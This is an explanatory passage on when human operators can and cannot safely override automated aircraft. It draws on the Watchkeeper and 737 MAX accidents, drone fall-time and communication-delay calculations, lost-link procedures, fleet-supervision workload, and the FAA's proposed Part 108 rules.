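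Having two operators with separate controllers adds another hazard. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for safety incidents, examined a drone flight in which the arm/disarm settings on two remote pilots' controllers probably no longer matched. One was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. The pilots' checklist did not require them to compare the settings, so they could easily miss the difference before handing over control.

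### WK050: an engine cut at 40 feet

Watchkeeper's crews cannot fly it by hand, but they can cut its engine. On 13 June 2018, WK050 was landing at West Wales Airport. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* gives the sequence from the official report:

1. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and veered to the right.
2. The computer did not register that it had landed.
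3. Near the end of the runway, the computer automatically aborted the landing, increased power and climbed away.
4. When the aircraft was 40 feet up, the pilot cut the engine.
5. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

The tree was less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day. According to the official report, the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its automatic go-around, and they could have commanded another approach.

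Cutting the engine makes sense for an aircraft that is running off the end of a runway, so the crew may have believed that WK050 was still on the ground. If it climbed at 500 feet per minute (an illustrative figure), it took about five seconds to reach 40 feet, and that belief would have been about five seconds out of date. Alternatively, the pilot may have known that the aircraft was flying but believed that it was out of control. That would be a failure of projection, since the pilot would have misjudged what the aircraft would do next.

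The public evidence does not settle this. BBC News does not report what was on the crew's screens. The Ministry of Defence (2019) redacted the official report before releasing it, partly because it judged that disclosing some technical details would harm a contractor's commercial interests.

The computer had not registered the landing, so its status was still "in flight" when the aircraft was on the runway. Seconds later the aircraft was flying again, so that status was correct and the crew's command no longer suited the situation. The crew would have been right to distrust the computer at touchdown, but its plan was safer than their command by the time they acted.

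This is strong evidence against the claim that human control is always safer, but it does not show that automation generally deserves more trust than its operators. WK006's automation landed long and failed to detect the touchdown, and a manual abort could have saved the aircraft. Accident records are also biased, because a successful override often leaves no wreck and no public inquiry. The value of an override depends on whether the human has better information than the software at the moment of acting.

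The Watchkeeper crew had little help working that out. Janes reports criticism of the Ministry of Defence for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". A screen that clearly displayed "automatic go-around in progress" would give a crew a reason to wait, provided they had learned what the aircraft would do next.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that had to be repeated

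The 737 MAX is a crewed airliner, but two of its crashes show how hard it is to override automation when false data keep triggering the same command. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose if the angle of attack became too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted. On each flight it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes. MCAS moved the horizontal tail at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, a total of 2.5 degrees. A pilot could stop and reverse this with a switch on the control column. But if the vane's reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

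Incomplete corrections added up. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree MCAS command, the horizontal stabilizer would end every cycle half a degree further towards nose-down. After five cycles, the remaining error would equal a full MCAS command.

On the Lion Air flight, the vane feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the nose-down commands more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

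Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar fault, a tail motor running by itself, and respond within about four seconds. If the movement continued, they would use two switches to cut electric power to the motor. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without simulating the failed vane, so the test pilots did not face the other effects of the false reading. These included a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. A congressional investigation found that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. The Lion Air crew's manual also did not describe MCAS.

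An override was possible, though. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the tail motor and finished the flight.

The Ethiopian crew also cut the electrical power, following instructions that Boeing had sent out after the first crash. They then had to move the tail back with a hand-turned wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had made recovery harder by leaving the engines near take-off thrust, which increased the speed. But the procedure worked only at speeds where a person could turn the wheel, and the crew was also dealing with false warnings about the speed.

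The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Comparing the vanes makes a false command less likely, and the limits let pilots override one if it still occurs. A remote operator needs the same protection, so a command to stop an automatic action should stay in force until the operator cancels it.

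### The time budget

Pilots in a climbing airliner have minutes at best to take control, but when a multicopter loses lift there are only seconds. An MK30 that stops its propellers at 66 metres, as one did in December 2024, reaches the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance. An override must come sooner than that, because the drone needs height to stop falling.

Let h be the starting height, t the time until thrust returns, and a the drone's upward deceleration at full thrust. The drone falls ½gt² before thrust returns, by which time its speed is gt. It then needs a further (gt)²/(2a) to stop:

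h = ½gt² + (gt)²/(2a)

Suppose its propellers can produce twice its weight, so that a = g. The equation becomes h = gt², and from 66 metres:

t = √(66/9.8) ≈ 2.6 seconds

Communication takes up part of the available time. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal from aircraft to satellite to ground takes at least 0.24 seconds, and the command takes as long to return. Compressing video and processing messages add further delay. A direct radio link is faster. The table is based on assumed delays of 0.1 seconds each way for a direct link and 0.3 seconds for the propellers to restart.

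| | Direct radio | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Time before thrust must return | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Data reach the operator | 0.1 s | 0.24 s |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.1 s | 0.24 s |
| Propellers restart | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| **Left for the human** | **2.1 s** | **About 1.8 s** |

In simulator experiments with self-driving cars, drivers take two to three seconds on average to resume control after an urgent alarm, and some take much longer. Those drivers are already behind the wheel with the road in view, whereas a drone operator may have to find the right aircraft on a screen and decide whether its altitude reading is accurate. The operator may also see a message that the drone has landed, as WK031's crew did.

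If an operator needed 5 seconds in total, including the delays, the drone would have to start falling from about 245 metres by the same formula, though air resistance would reduce that figure. A human on the ground is therefore not a realistic safeguard against this kind of failure at delivery heights. The drone needs to detect the false landing itself, or avoid stopping its propellers in the first place.

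Wings give a person much more time to take over, because the aircraft can glide. An aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends, at 25 metres per second, takes about 26 seconds to come down from 66 metres. This is partly why the pilot outside at Lydd had time to check the throttles before taking over. A fault that develops slowly also leaves more time. WK006's crew, for instance, had almost a minute to abort.

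### When the link is lost

Without a link, nobody can override the software, and the aircraft follows instructions chosen before the flight. It may continue its mission, hold its position, climb to regain the signal, fly home, land immediately or shut down. Short interruptions are common, so the software usually waits before responding. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres during a ten-second wait.

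If an aircraft loses its command link, flying home requires a correct position, a safe route and enough battery. Landing immediately requires less, but the nearest ground may be a road. Jamming can block the command link and satellite navigation together, so the aircraft has to fly home just when it can no longer determine its position.

A drone crashed in Brixton, London, on 18 January 2018 after its pilot lost the ability to intervene just as an automatic landing needed correcting. According to the AAIB, the drone met winds above its manufacturer's limits and could not hold its position. A position warning and an automatic attempt to return home then triggered a software error, which commanded a landing in the wrong place. The drone lost its link to the pilot during the descent, probably because it had drifted over a five-storey building that blocked the signal, and it hit a tree.

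Preparation can still limit the harm. When a Watchkeeper's engine failed near Cyprus in May 2022, the aircraft flew automatically to a preset emergency point over the sea. The Army lost the aircraft, but it did not crash into a town. Another Watchkeeper lost contact there in October 2020 after a power failure in its electronics. It followed its lost-link procedure and tried to land by itself, but its nose-wheel steering failed and it ran off the runway.

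### One person and several aircraft

An operator supervising a fleet must divide attention between aircraft, which makes it harder to notice a problem and act in time. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for controlling drones, notes that larger fleets can increase the operator's workload and reduce their situational awareness. Many interfaces make this worse by scattering information across camera feeds, data panels and flat maps.

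Researchers estimate how many drones one person can control with a measure called *fan-out*. In its simplest form:

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is how long a drone works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends giving one. If each instruction takes 10 seconds and keeps a drone busy for 120 seconds, the fan-out is 12.

But an operator with 12 such drones has no free time. With six, the operator is busy half the time. An emergency at a random moment then has a 50% chance of arriving during another task, which takes an average of 5 more seconds to finish. The average extra delay is therefore 2.5 seconds, almost all the time available to save the falling drone in the earlier example.

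The calculation also assumes that each drone needs help independently of the others. If a storm, a jammer or a bad software update affects all 12 at once, the last one waits 110 seconds for the operator's attention. A common-mode failure therefore disables the human safeguard as well as the sensors, because one person can respond to only one aircraft at a time.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, summarises the best evidence for fleet supervision, which comes from DARPA trials. In the CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. In later field studies, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly passed a threshold for overload.

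Those results support giving one person broad control of a fleet's mission. They are much weaker evidence that the same person could rescue an individual aircraft, because supervising 100 robots does not require reacting to each one within seconds. *GURU* proposes a division of work that fits this evidence, in which the human sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorises important actions, while each aircraft does its own time-critical estimation and flying. Every aircraft must therefore carry safeguards against a wrong state estimate before one person supervises many.

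### What the rules require

*GURU* explains that US rules for small drones still limit each person to one aircraft at a time unless they have a waiver. The limit applies to flying the drone, acting as the responsible remote pilot, and serving as visual observer.

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, to allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would make an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of the whole operation, while flight coordinators would oversee individual flights. These roles suit highly automated fleets, but a person in either role could do little to protect against a failure that lasts three seconds.

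The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). This would not apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. To yield, the crewed aircraft's pilot would have to see a small drone in time, and the drone's supervisor on the ground might not know the aircraft is there. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

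The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). On 8 December the rule was still under the federal review that began on 10 July. Until it takes effect, companies that want one person to supervise several small drones need the FAA's permission.
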